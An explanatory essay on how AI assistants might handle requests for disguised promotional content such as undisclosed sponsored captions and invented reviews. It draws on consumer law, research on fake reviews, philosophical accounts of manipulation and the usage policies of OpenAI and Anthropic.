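# How AI assistants should answer requests for disguised promotional content

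## What a request for disguised promotion is and how an assistant can answer it

Disguised promotion is content that advances a seller's interests while appearing to come from someone with no stake. For example, an influencer might praise a serum without saying that the brand gave it to her, an employee might recommend his company's software on a forum as if he were a satisfied customer, or a café might publish reviews from invented diners. Sellers did this long before AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude existed, but the writing took time or money, and an assistant can now do it in seconds.

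Disguised promotion often contains no false sentences, but it leaves out the material connection between speaker and seller. A material connection is a payment, gift, job or other tie that readers would not expect and that could change how they weigh the message. Disclosure means telling readers that this connection exists. Labeling the text as written by AI does not disclose it.

An ordinary request might come from a user with a modest following who writes, "A skincare brand sent me its new vitamin C serum. Write an Instagram caption in my voice, short and warm, about how much I like it." She tells the assistant that the serum was a gift but doesn't say whether her followers should know. The assistant can respond in four ways.

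Silent compliance means writing only the caption: "My mornings have a new favourite step. Light, smells of oranges, and I keep skipping foundation." The caption doesn't mention the gift.

To advise disclosure, the assistant writes the same caption and adds a note below it saying that the user should tell her followers in the post that the brand gave her the product. Her followers don't see the note, only the text she decides to copy.

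When an assistant inserts a disclosure, it opens the caption with "Gifted by" and the brand's name. The user has to delete the disclosure to post the caption without it.

The assistant can refuse the whole request and write no caption, or it can refuse only the deceptive element and write an honest version of the rest. In a partial refusal, it would tell her that it will not present the serum as a chance discovery, and offer a caption that presents it as a gift. The result here is much like inserting a disclosure, except that the assistant also states a limit. The two approaches differ more when a user wants something that an added disclosure cannot make honest.

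### The five test requests

How well each response works depends on the request, so the same five serve as test cases throughout.

1. The caption above. The user mentions a gift or a fee and does not bring up disclosure.
2. The same caption, with an instruction: "Don't make it look like an ad, and leave out that they paid me."
3. An employee of a software company wants a forum post written "as a customer who switched last year".
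4. A café owner wants twenty five-star reviews, each by a different invented customer with a name, an order and a style of writing.
5. A marketing firm has built an automated product on a model. The product writes promotional posts for client brands and publishes them on a schedule, and nobody reads the assistant's remarks.

| Request | What the assistant knows of the connection | Does anyone ask for concealment? | Does the speaker exist? | Texts | Does a person read the reply? |
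|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gifted product | Gift or fee, mentioned in passing | No | Yes | One | Yes |
| 2. Hidden payment | Payment, stated | Yes, in words | Yes | One | Yes |
| 3. Employee as customer | Job, stated | Yes, through the role | The employee does, the customer does not | One | Yes |
| 4. Invented reviews | The owner's own interest | Yes, by design | No | Twenty | Yes |
| 5. Automated posting | Depends on the firm's instructions | Varies | Varies | No fixed limit | No |

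The user in request 1 may have an innocent reason for not mentioning disclosure. She may plan to switch on the platform's paid-partnership label when she posts, or she may not know that a free serum counts. The instruction in request 2 rules out both explanations. The twenty reviews in request 4 do more harm than a single false post because they also falsify the review count and average rating. They are fake engagement, which means reviews, comments, likes or followers that do not come from the real, independent people they appear to come from. When a business uses fake engagement to make an opinion look widespread among unconnected people, it is called astroturfing. Request 5 removes the channel the assistant would need to give advice.

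A single company can be an example of several of these cases. In April 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller. The FTC alleged that employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews that appeared on TruHeight's website under customers' names, and that bots ran fake social media profiles that posted software-generated comments on the company's pages. TruHeight settled, and the FTC's final order requires the company and its two principals to pay $750,000.

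### The parties and what they want

The user wants a text that sounds natural and promotes effectively. She usually also wants to stay out of trouble, even if she has not thought about how. The operator is the business that builds a product on a model and sets the model's instructions (OpenAI calls it a developer). It wants a tool that does what customers pay for without bringing complaints or lawsuits. In request 5, only the operator gives instructions.

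Brands pay other people to promote their products because buyers are sceptical of what a seller says about itself. This gives brands a motive to hide the payment, although they also face legal risk when an influencer hides it. Platforms depend on readers trusting what they host, and many ban incentivised reviews entirely.

The third-party reader takes no part in the conversation but reads the finished content and wants to know how much weight to give it. Reviews matter to many such readers. *Fake and misleading reviews*, an announcement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, cites a finding by the consumer group Which? that 89% of people use reviews when researching a product or service. Of all the parties, the third-party reader has the most to lose from concealment, and he is the only one who cannot speak to the assistant, the user or the brand before the text is published.

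### The legal duty to disclose

Consumer law partly protects that reader. In the United States, the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which were in the federal code as of June 2026, explain how the agency interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on deceptive practices. The Guides are not binding law, so to act against a post, the agency has to make its case under the Act.

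Under the Guides, an endorser must clearly and conspicuously disclose any connection to the seller that might materially affect the weight of the endorsement and that the audience would not reasonably expect. Free products count even when the brand asks for nothing in return. In one FTC example, which is close to request 1, a manufacturer sends a woodworking influencer an expensive lathe in the hope of a mention, and he praises it in his videos. He should say that he got it free if a significant minority of viewers likely do not know that. A film star in a television commercial does not have to disclose that she was paid, because viewers assume it. In another example, which matches request 3 almost exactly, an employee of a robot maker promotes its new product on a discussion board whose members do not know where he works. He should disclose that he works for the company.

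The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), or Consumer Review Rule, is binding and took full effect on 21 October 2024. It forbids businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews or testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. It also forbids paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and bars officers and managers from reviewing their own company without disclosing their position. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters sent to ten companies that December, puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

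The Rule imposes no general duty to disclose a payment, so an influencer's hidden fee falls under the Guides and Section 5. The Rule does cover the café owner's invented customers once their reviews appear. Request 3 falls between these cases because the Rule's provisions on insiders cover officers, managers, and businesses that solicit or spread staff endorsements, but not an ordinary employee who posts a review unprompted. The Guides cover that employee.

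In Britain, Schedule 20 to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lists commercial practices that are always considered unfair. One paragraph, in force since April 2025, bans submitting or commissioning fake reviews and reviews that conceal an incentive. A separate entry bans falsely presenting oneself as a consumer. *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from the regulator, the CMA, defines "review" broadly enough to include blogs, videos and social media posts. A review can count as commissioned if the reviewer was given a free product or if a company asked its staff to write it. The CMA thinks that offering only a chance in a prize draw is unlikely to count as commissioning, whereas the FTC in the United States lists the possibility of winning a prize among material connections.

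The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* of 2005 (consolidated version of May 2022) governs disguised promotion in the European Union. Its annex blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including paid editorial content that hides the payment and posing as a consumer. A 2019 amendment, which EU Monitor summarises, added fake consumer reviews. According to *Turning Stars into Trust* (2025), a position paper from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, EU law still addresses such reviews only partly, and enforcement is insufficient and inconsistent.

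Several parties can be responsible for one post. Under the American Guides, the advertiser is responsible for unexpected connections that its endorsers fail to disclose, and should instruct them, monitor them and act when they don't comply. The endorser and any advertising agency or review broker involved in the post may also be liable. The British ban likewise covers traders, influencers and marketing companies. Automation does not obviously change any of this. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK, the CMA (2026) repeated that the same consumer protection rules apply to AI agents as to any other product or service. The position of companies that make writing tools is less settled. Mondaq's *FTC Updates* (2025) recorded that the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that let subscribers generate false reviews.

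American enforcement of the Rule started slowly. DLA Piper (2025) counted one case up to December 2025, against Growth Cave, which had allegedly used testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for it. A case against TruHeight followed in April 2026. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a May complaint against a sham home-repair business. A suit against Digital Forensics, a firm that sold help to sextortion victims, came in October.

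In Britain, the CMA opened five investigations into reviews in March 2026. One concerns whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria, and another concerns whether Pasta Evangelists gave undisclosed discounts for five-star ratings. The regulator had reached no conclusions when it announced the investigations. It can fine a company up to 10% of global turnover without going to court, but it does not seem to have used that power on reviews. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reported 20 investigations of all kinds and 7 settlements by mid-October, and BCLP's *CMA Uses New Consumer Powers To Fine Firms £6 Million* (2026) traces 7 settlements to a group of cases about pricing. None of the cases on either side of the Atlantic is about a single influencer's caption, so the user in request 1 has a real duty but, to judge by these cases,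 a small chance of hearing from a regulator about it.

### Hidden payment and invented speaker

An undisclosed paid endorsement by someone who tried the product and liked it is true but leaves out the payment. Disclosing the payment lets readers decide how much to discount the endorsement. The CMA accordingly lets traders pay for reviews as long as readers are told about the incentive and the review reflects a genuine experience.

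Disclosure cannot fix a review from an invented customer, because the only accurate disclosure would be that the customer does not exist, and the text would then no longer be a review. In other advertising, the Guides allow actors to be presented as customers if the advertiser clearly says they are not actual consumers, and an obviously fictional scene of two shoppers discussing detergent is not an endorsement at all. Such scenes do not belong on a review page, because people go there to read about real experiences.

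A testimonial has to describe a real experience, and having a real person give it does not guarantee that. Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) recounts the allegation that Digital Forensics paid rideshare drivers to write reviews and to photograph its paperwork in different places, as though it had done work there. The drivers were real people, but they had not been customers, and a note saying "I was paid for this" would not have corrected the false claim that they had.

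The same problem can occur in request 1. In the sample caption, the serum smells of oranges, but the user never told the assistant what it smells like. If she has not opened the bottle, "Gifted by" discloses the gift but not that the smell is made up. For disclosure to work, the assistant has to keep to what the user reports, ask her for details, or leave a gap for her to fill.

A review can also be deceptive because the payment depends on what it says. The FTC gives the example of a manufacturer that offers genuine purchasers $20 each for positive reviews. These reviews are deceptive even if every reviewer discloses the $20, because the payment requires praise. If the manufacturer had offered the $20 for any review, positive or negative, disclosure would have been the right remedy. The CMA also considers that submitting an incentivised review to a platform that bans such reviews is likely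 to mislead.

The employee in Request 3 may well use the software and like it, and she is free to recommend it as an employee. But the phrase "as a customer who switched last year" would contradict the disclosure "I work for the company", and under the Guides nothing else in a message may contradict its disclosure. The assistant would therefore have to do more than add a disclosure. It would have to remove the claim that she is a customer and rewrite the post from her perspective as an employee.

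### Three tests for a response

The law does not cover what an assistant should do for a user who may be about to comply with it anyway. Developers also set their own rules for their models. The comparison of the four responses uses three tests.

Respecting the user means giving her the help she asked for, treating her as an adult who may have honest plans, and telling her what she would want to know before she posts. It rules out lecturing her or secretly changing her text.

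Respect for third-party readers depends on whether the finished text lets them judge it properly. A response does well on this measure if readers learn about the connection, whether the user or the assistant disclosed it. If readers don't learn about it, the response does badly, even if the assistant gave the user good advice that the user ignored.

Norms against manipulation concern how a text persuades, whereas the test of respect for readers concerns how things turn out for them. A text manipulates when it bypasses the reader's judgement, for instance because it would no longer persuade a reader who knew who was behind it. Even if the serum is excellent and every follower who buys it is pleased, the user in request 2 wants a caption that persuades by hiding the payment, and an assistant that writes it helps to hide that payment.

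A response can pass one test and fail another. If the assistant writes the caption in request 1 without mentioning disclosure, the user gets exactly what she wanted, and her readers lose nothing if she already plans to label the post. If she does not know she has to label it, the same reply leaves her at legal risk and her followers misinformed. The assistant usually cannot tell from her message whether she knows.

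## What the disguise does to readers

A follower who sees the serum caption from request 1 has not tried the serum, so she treats the praise as evidence about it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the writer would have said the same about a bad serum. An independent user probably wouldn't have, but someone who hopes for more gifts from the brand might. The follower can't tell from the caption alone which of them wrote it.

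### How readers discount a sales message

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, gave the name persuasion knowledge to what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. A shopper who hears a car salesman call a car reliable knows that he earns a commission and would probably praise any car on the lot. She can give the remark less weight without thinking that he is lying, and she may also think a little less of him. The model covers both reactions, because consumers use a sales attempt to adjust their view of the marketer as well as the product. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe work that draws on the idea in consumer psychology, advertising and many other fields.

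A shopper can discount a salesman's remark because she knows he is a salesman. A reader of disguised promotion may know just as much about advertising, but she has no reason to apply that knowledge to what looks like a stranger's opinion.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks a product has a 50% chance of being good. Independent reviewers praise good products 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, while paid reviewers praise everything. After seeing praise, the reader can update her belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Because she started at even odds, the new probability that the product is good equals the chance that a good product gets praise, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance that a bad product gets praise.

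If she knows the reviewer is independent, her belief rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If she knows the seller paid the reviewer, praise was certain whatever the product was like, so her belief stays at 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

Now suppose that nobody labels the reviews and she believes that 10% of reviewers are paid. A good product gets praise with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, and a bad one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. After she reads a review that praises the product, her belief that it is good is 0.82 / 1.10, or about 75%. If that review was paid for, it raises her belief by about 25 points without containing any information about the product, whereas the same review with the payment disclosed would not have changed her belief.

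| What the reader believes about the reviewer | Chance the product is good, after praise | Chance the product is good, after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly independent | 80% | 20% |
| 10% likely to be paid | 75% | 20% |
| 50% likely to be paid | 60% | 20% |
| Certainly paid | 50% | Paid reviewers never criticise |

Honest reviewers lose credibility too. When the reader thinks that half of all reviewers are paid, praise raises her belief that the product is good to only 0.9 / 1.5, or 60%. That is a gain of 10 points instead of 30, even if the praise comes from a customer who loved the product and took no money. Criticism remains as persuasive as before because nobody in the example pays for it.

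The assumption that paid reviewers praise everything is harsh on the influencer in request 1, who may really like the serum. Suppose instead that people who receive free products praise the good ones 95% of the time and the bad ones 60% of the time. A reader who knows about the gift and initially gives the serum a 50% chance of being good would raise that to about 61% after reading the praise. Disclosure makes the influencer's praise less persuasive, but the praise is still some evidence that the serum is good.

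The café owner's twenty reviews in request 4 persuade through their number. Even if a reader thinks that half of all reviewers are paid, each favourable review multiplies her odds that the café is good by 1.5. Five reviews raise her confidence from 50% to 88%, and twenty raise it above 99.9%, but only if she assumes that the reviewers are twenty separate people, each of whom may or may not be paid. If she thinks there is an even chance that one person invented the whole batch, her confidence stays at about 50%, since twenty independent diners would rarely agree so completely even about a good café. The owner wants a different name, order and writing style for each customer so that she won't suspect the reviews came from one person.

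The direction of these effects does not depend on the numbers chosen. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, proved that a positive review raises such a reader's estimate of quality as long as she sees any chance that it is genuine. They also proved that the effect is larger when she trusts reviews more and when she is less certain about the product beforehand. In the example with 10% paid reviewers, someone who starts 90% sure that the product is good moves only to about 96%. Disguised praise should therefore raise readers' estimates most for products they know little about, such as a new serum from a small brand.

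### Fake reviews and what people buy

Real shoppers don't calculate like this, and they might see through fake praise or ignore it. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 10,000 UK adults, reported in a later version of *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023). In February 2020, participants visited a website that resembled Amazon, chose between headphones, dash-cams and cordless vacuum cleaners, and then picked one of five products at the same price. The consumer group Which? had tested all five and rated one a Best Buy, one a Don't Buy and the others in between, but the website did not show these ratings. A lottery gave some participants the product they had picked, so they had a reason to choose well.

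The researchers randomly varied what people saw about the Don't Buy product.

| What participants saw for the worst product | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Genuine ratings and reviews | 10.5% |
| Star rating inflated to 4.8 out of 5 | 16.3% |
| Inflated rating and fake written reviews | 23.1% |
| Inflated rating and clumsy, obviously suspicious fake reviews | 21.5% |
| Inflated rating, fake reviews and a platform endorsement | 24.8% |
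| All of these except the clumsy reviews, plus a banner warning about fake reviews | About 19% |

Inflated star ratings and fake reviews together more than doubled the share of people who chose the worst product and reduced the share who chose the best one from 28.3% to 23.1%. To put a value on these mistakes, Akesson and colleagues asked another 1,000 people, who had full information about the products, what they would pay for each. The researchers estimated that the fake ratings and reviews cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent.

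The clumsy reviews worked almost as well as the better ones, even though two of them were about face cream and some reviewers mentioned that the seller had offered them money. Participants who saw this version were 3.8 percentage points less likely to say they had read the reviews, so some may have looked only at the star ratings and missed the mentions of money.

Distrusting reviews helped only partly. Fake ratings and reviews cost people who said they did not trust Amazon reviews about 8 cents per dollar, compared with 13 cents for those who did. Frequent Amazon users did worse than occasional ones, and their experience of online shopping seems to have made them faster but not more careful. They spent about 30 seconds less on the task and relied more on the star ratings and reviews, which the researchers had manipulated.

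The warning banner included a notice that some reviews might be fake and tips for spotting them. It cut the harm by about 44%, but the people it steered away from the worst product mostly chose a mediocre one, and the share choosing the Best Buy did not rise. The worked example would lead us to expect this, because a general warning makes readers trust praise less without showing them which praise to trust.

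The experiment is more relevant to request 4 than to request 1. Akesson and colleagues attached the fake praise to the worst of five products, and participants had to choose one of the five. Hiding a gift would harm readers less if the praise were honest and the serum decent.

However, sellers who buy reviews tend to have poor products. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. They recorded by hand which products were buying reviews, then tracked their ratings, sales ranks, advertising and prices. Some of these products already had many reviews and high ratings, as the same researchers report in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, but most were of low quality. Buying reviews raised a product's rating only briefly but had a large effect on sales. A sudden, temporary change in Amazon's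 policy helped the researchers separate this effect from that of the sellers' other marketing.

Ratings fall back partly because disappointed buyers complain. In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?*, Hollenbeck describes a backlash in which products with fake reviews get a disproportionate share of one-star reviews. Those one-star reviews help later shoppers, but only after earlier ones have bought the product.

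Fake reviews can also influence shoppers who read only the AI-written summary that some platforms now display above the individual reviews. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* finds that these summaries are more positive, relative to a product's average rating, when the product has more fake reviews. It also reports some evidence that this improves the sales ranks of sellers who manipulate reviews. Shoppers who read only the summary don't see the repeated phrases or suspicious dates that can reveal fake reviews.

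### Whether people or software can spot the fakes

Readers would need less protection if they could recognise disguised promotion from the text. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 288 UK adults and 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were genuine Amazon reviews, and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 wrote the rest from product descriptions. After studying how real customers write, the researchers told the model to vary the length, keep a casual tone, avoid semicolons and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Participants knew that some reviews were fake and had to find them.

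Participants asked to tell real reviews from fake ones were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the fake ones. Their average confidence rating was about 67, but participants who were more confident or knew more about language models were no more accurate.

Participants applied a kind of persuasion knowledge, but it misled them about half the time. Their suspicion of enthusiastic reviews helped them catch five-star fakes but also made them reject genuine five-star reviews. Fake negative reviews fooled them more often. In the worked example, criticism keeps its full weight because nobody pays for it. A seller who wanted to damage a competitor could exploit the assumption that criticism is unpaid.

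Seven language models did no better than the people, with accuracy between 35.6% and 50%. Most labelled nearly every review real. ChatGPT o1 recognised the reviews it had written only about 1% of the time. These were general-purpose models from early 2025 with no special training for the task. Meng and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a detector trained on fake reviews performed well, but other researchers they cite found that detectors may fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. The results come from one product category and 50 reviews, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer models or other kinds of text.

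Even a perfect detector of AI writing would often misidentify disguised promotion, because a genuine customer may use an assistant to tidy up an honest review, and a paid reviewer may write every word herself. A detector of disguised promotion would have to find the payment, which leaves no reliable trace in the text.

Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof that reviewers bought the product. This would stop the café owner's invented customers if the site could match reviews to real bills, but it would not stop the reviewers in the Facebook groups. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) explain how those deals work in *Misinformation and Mistrust*. The reviewer buys the product on Amazon with her own money and posts a five-star review, which carries the "verified purchase" mark. The seller then refunds her through PayPal and sometimes adds $5 to $10. Similarly, a follower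 of the influencer in request 2 could verify that she owns the serum and still not learn that the brand paid her.

### Whether readers already assume that everything is advertising

Some audiences expect endorsers to be paid, like the viewers of the film star's commercial in the FTC's Guides, but people don't treat everything online as advertising, so a hidden payment can still deceive them. The user in request 2 asks the assistant to hide the payment because she expects some of her followers to believe that she is speaking for herself. If they already took every caption for an advertisement, she would gain nothing by leaving the payment out.

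In July 2023, Gandhi and colleagues asked 401 shoppers how many Amazon products out of 100 had paid-for fake reviews. The average answer was 31, compared with 19 in the researchers' own data. The shoppers overestimated the problem, but they were far from assuming that every product had fake reviews.

They also could not identify the products with purchased reviews. Each participant looked at ten product pages, estimated the chance that each product had purchased reviews, and earned more money for more accurate estimates. The average estimate was 42% for products with purchased reviews and 39% for products without them. In a follow-up with 100 other participants, who could also read the reviews, the averages were 35.2% and 34.8%.

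General suspicion cannot replace disclosure, because readers apply it almost equally to honest and dishonest sellers. The reader in the worked example, who correctly believes that half of all reviewers are paid, is right on average when praise raises her confidence to 60%, but she can't tell which reviews should raise it to 80% and which should leave it at 50%. Gandhi and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled how shoppers interpret Amazon ratings. With fake reviews in the market, shoppers typically overrated products with bought reviews and underrated those without.

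The researchers then simulated the market with and without fake reviews. Fake reviews increased sales by about 25% on average for products whose sellers bought them and reduced sales of honest sellers' products by about 4%. Honest sellers cut their prices to compete, which returned some of the loss to shoppers and left a net loss of roughly 1% of the purchase price or less. Shoppers lost far more, 12 cents per dollar, in the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, where everyone in the fake-review groups faced a heavily promoted bad product and prices could not change.

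Suspicion protects people to some extent. In the simulations, shoppers who mistrusted reviews lost slightly less to fake ones than those who trusted them completely. In a revised version of *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude that most of the harm comes from false information that leads to worse purchases. They find that mistrust also causes mistakes, but that lower prices largely offset these, because sellers compete harder on price when ratings count for less. Honest sellers bear much of the cost, since a good reputation earns them less than it should.

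All of this evidence comes from shopping sites. Followers of a well-known beauty influencer may expect more recommendations to be paid for than Amazon shoppers do, and members of a small software forum, like the one in request 3, may expect far fewer. Neither group can tell from a single post whether its expectation is correct.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Fake praise harmed shoppers in the experiments by leading them to worse products. A truthful post about a good serum does no such harm, so an objection to it has to rest on how it influences people. Philosophers have given several accounts of when influence becomes manipulation.

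The first account treats manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum develop this idea for digital technology in *Online Manipulation* (2019). Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The three authors accept that manipulation can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to make decisions that are really their own.

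The influencer's post in request 2 clearly meets the first part of this definition, since followers can see the recommendation but not the brand behind it. The second part is harder to apply. Trusting someone who seems to have no stake is usually sensible, and it seems odd to call a sensible habit a weakness. But a follower who relies on apparent independence and can't check it is still vulnerable to anyone willing to fake it. On this reading, the post is manipulative because the brand has arranged part of the evidence the follower uses to decide and has hidden its own role.

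According to the American philosopher Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator himself accepts for them. Someone who inflames a friend's jealousy over a harmless remark does this even if the friend recognizes the attempt, because Noggle's account doesn't require the influence to be hidden.

A follower of the influencer in request 2 may end up with a true belief about the serum, but she also falsely believes that nobody paid for the recommendation, so she gives the praise more weight. The influencer would not want to hide the payment unless she knew it affected how people weigh a recommendation, so by her own standards she is trying to get her followers to make a mistake.

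Followers can't check whether the payment changed the influencer's opinion. She might argue that she would have praised the serum anyway, so hiding the payment keeps them from wrongly discounting her words. But an influencer who disliked the serum could say the same, and a reader who knows only that the influencer was paid is right to discount the praise in either case. If she believes her opinion deserves full weight despite the payment, she can disclose the payment and explain why.

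Michael Klenk, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, argues that manipulators are careless. In his view, they choose a way of influencing people because it works, and don't care whether it gives those people good reasons. Such influence is often hidden, but it doesn't have to be. Unlike Noggle's account, Klenk's doesn't require that manipulators want anyone to make a mistake, only that they don't care whether anyone does.

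The user in request 2 shows this indifference. She removes the mention of payment because it would give readers a reason to discount the post. She is indifferent even though every remaining sentence is true, because she chose those sentences for their effect. An automated product like the one in request 5 can operate with the same indifference on a larger scale if the marketing firm has set it up to publish whatever sells and nobody checks whether the posts help readers judge the brands.

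The deliberate concealment in request 2 is manipulation under all three accounts, but they give different results for request 1. Suppose the user doesn't mention the gift in her caption because it never occurred to her that it mattered. Her followers are equally misinformed whatever her reason for leaving it out, but she isn't trying to cause a mistake, so she isn't manipulating them under Noggle's account. It is doubtful that the hidden influence account applies either, since she isn't hiding anything on purpose, although the brand may be if it sent the serum hoping for praise that looked spontaneous. Klenk's account could still apply if she gave no thought to what her followers needed to know, but not if she honestly tried to inform them and didn't know that a free product should be disclosed.

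The accounts also differ on what a disclosure line would fix. If manipulation is hidden influence, a line that readers notice and understand removes the hidden part. On Noggle's account, it corrects the false belief about independence, but the rest of the caption could still mislead, for instance by playing on followers' worries about their skin. On Klenk's account, disclosure isn't enough if the speaker doesn't care whether readers have good reason to buy. A brand could add "Paid partnership" only because its lawyers insisted, then fill the caption with whatever sells, true or not.

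## What AI developers' policies and behaviour guidelines say

AI developers need rules even for cases that philosophers can leave in dispute, such as the forgetful influencer in request 1. They set these rules out in usage policies and behaviour guidelines. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a model, and the developer enforces it mainly against accounts. Behaviour guidelines describe how the model should act. The influencer must follow the usage policy when she uses the caption, while the assistant that writes it is meant to follow the guidelines. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish both kinds of document.

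### OpenAI's usage policy

OpenAI once prohibited customers from building tools for this kind of writing. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), the company "clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators" in February 2021. In November 2022 it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and began using automated and manual monitoring to find violations. Its 2024 policy prohibited "false online engagement (e.g., comments, reviews)", which describes the café owner's twenty invented reviews in request 4 almost exactly.

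That phrase does not appear in the edition that took effect on 20 November 2026. Under the heading "Empower people", OpenAI now forbids customers to use its services "to manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit their vulnerabilities, and its examples include "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The company's summary of its latest changes covers model training, children, high-stakes uses, national security and resellers of model access, so OpenAI probably removed the words about reviews in an earlier revision.

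The general words still cover most of the test requests. A café owner who publishes praise from invented diners deceives people, and so does an employee who poses as a customer. The influencer in request 2 wants her followers to believe that nobody paid her, which is also deceit on an ordinary reading. "Impersonation" fits these cases less well, because it usually means pretending to be a particular person, and the employee only pretends to be a satisfied customer.

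Request 1 is harder to classify because the policy doesn't define deception. If an omission can be deceptive regardless of intent, as it can under American consumer law, the influencer breaks the policy when she posts the caption without mentioning the gift. If deception requires intent, she doesn't break it. Either way, the violation depends on what she does after the conversation, because the same caption is harmless if she switches on the platform's paid-partnership label. OpenAI warns customers that its rules do not replace their legal requirements or ethical obligations, so a user can comply with the policy and still be obliged to tell her followers about the gift.

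A general ban on deceit can cover practices that a ban on fake reviews might miss, such as an influencer's hidden fee. It also leaves room for legitimate work. Meng and colleagues had ChatGPT write fake reviews for an experiment and warned participants about them, whereas a seller could have used the same texts to deceive shoppers. The disadvantage is that a café owner who wants invented reviews has to work out for himself that "deceit" includes them, and some café owners think of them as ordinary marketing.

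OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas including housing, employment, insurance and medicine. Marketing is not one of the listed areas, so a firm with an automated product like the one in request 5 may let a model write and publish promotion without human review, as long as the posts aren't deceptive or spam.

### Fake reviews in OpenAI's narrower rules

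OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), updated in September, apply to businesses that sell through ChatGPT's shopping features. They prohibit merchants from using those features for deceptive marketing, and still list fake reviews as an example, along with fabricated endorsements and artificially inflated followers, likes or views. OpenAI also refuses to list services that sell followers or likes. It can remove a merchant's products or restrict the merchant's participation.

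These rules show what OpenAI considers deceptive, although they would not apply to a café owner who asks ChatGPT for reviews to post on an unrelated restaurant site. The general ban on deceit very likely covers both cases, because it would be strange for the company to treat a fabricated endorsement as deceptive in its own shop but acceptable elsewhere.

Political campaigns face much stricter rules. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid creating or automatically distributing fake endorsements, testimonials, comments "or other astroturfed activity". The restrictions apply to campaign messages produced at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. People may still use the service to draft speeches they will give themselves, or to brainstorm slogans that someone will deliver.

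OpenAI's rules for political and commercial content differ most on request 5. If the marketing firm's clients were candidates, OpenAI would forbid the product even if every post were honest, because it creates messages at scale and connects them to a distribution tool. Individually tailored messages would be forbidden even if a person reviewed them. The firm can build the same product for a skincare brand, and the usage policy restricts only the posts' effects on readers. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments time to adapt to AI in politics. It has no comparable rule for commerce, although people reading product reviews can't check who wrote them any better than voters reading political comments can.

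### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which took effect in September 2023, prohibited customers from using the company's products to "generate deceptive or misleading comments or reviews", a rule that covers even a single invented review. It separately prohibited spam and "coordinated inauthentic behavior", in which groups of accounts hide who is behind them, for example in a campaign to praise the same café.

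The 2023 policy also prohibited customers from presenting the model's output as written by a human. Read literally, this rule applies to the serum caption if the influencer posts it as her own writing. But she could comply by adding "written with AI" without telling her followers about the gift.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force from June 2024, widened the rule on reviews to cover "deceptive or misleading digital content such as fake reviews, comments, or media". A caption that hides a payment can fall under this wording even though it isn't a fake review. The rule forbids customers to generate such content, so it applies earlier than OpenAI's ban on using a service to deceive people. On a literal reading, the café owner breaks Anthropic's rule as soon as he generates the twenty reviews, before he posts any.

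The same policy forbade customers to invent "fake personas" that give a text a false author or hide where it came from, unless they had consent or a legal right. This fits the employee in request 3, who invents a customer to speak for her, and the café owner, who invents diners. The exception for consent or legal right makes sense for someone who writes on behalf of a real person, but it doesn't help the café owner, since an invented diner can't give consent.

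Two other provisions in the 2024 policy affect the marketing firm in request 5. One barred Anthropic's customers from building products that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour "by impairing decision-making". This resembles the second half of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, and is just as hard to apply to a reader who sensibly trusts a stranger's recommendation. The firm breaks the rule only if a false belief about who is speaking counts as impaired decision-making.

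Under the second provision, Anthropic classed "media or professional journalistic content" as high risk when customers generated and published it automatically. In high-risk areas, a qualified professional had to check any advice or recommendation before it reached the public, and the customer had to disclose its use of AI. The policy left open whether an advertisement counted as media content and whether "I love this serum" counted as a recommendation. A firm that answered yes to both would have needed someone to check its posts, and that person could also have noticed a missing disclosure.

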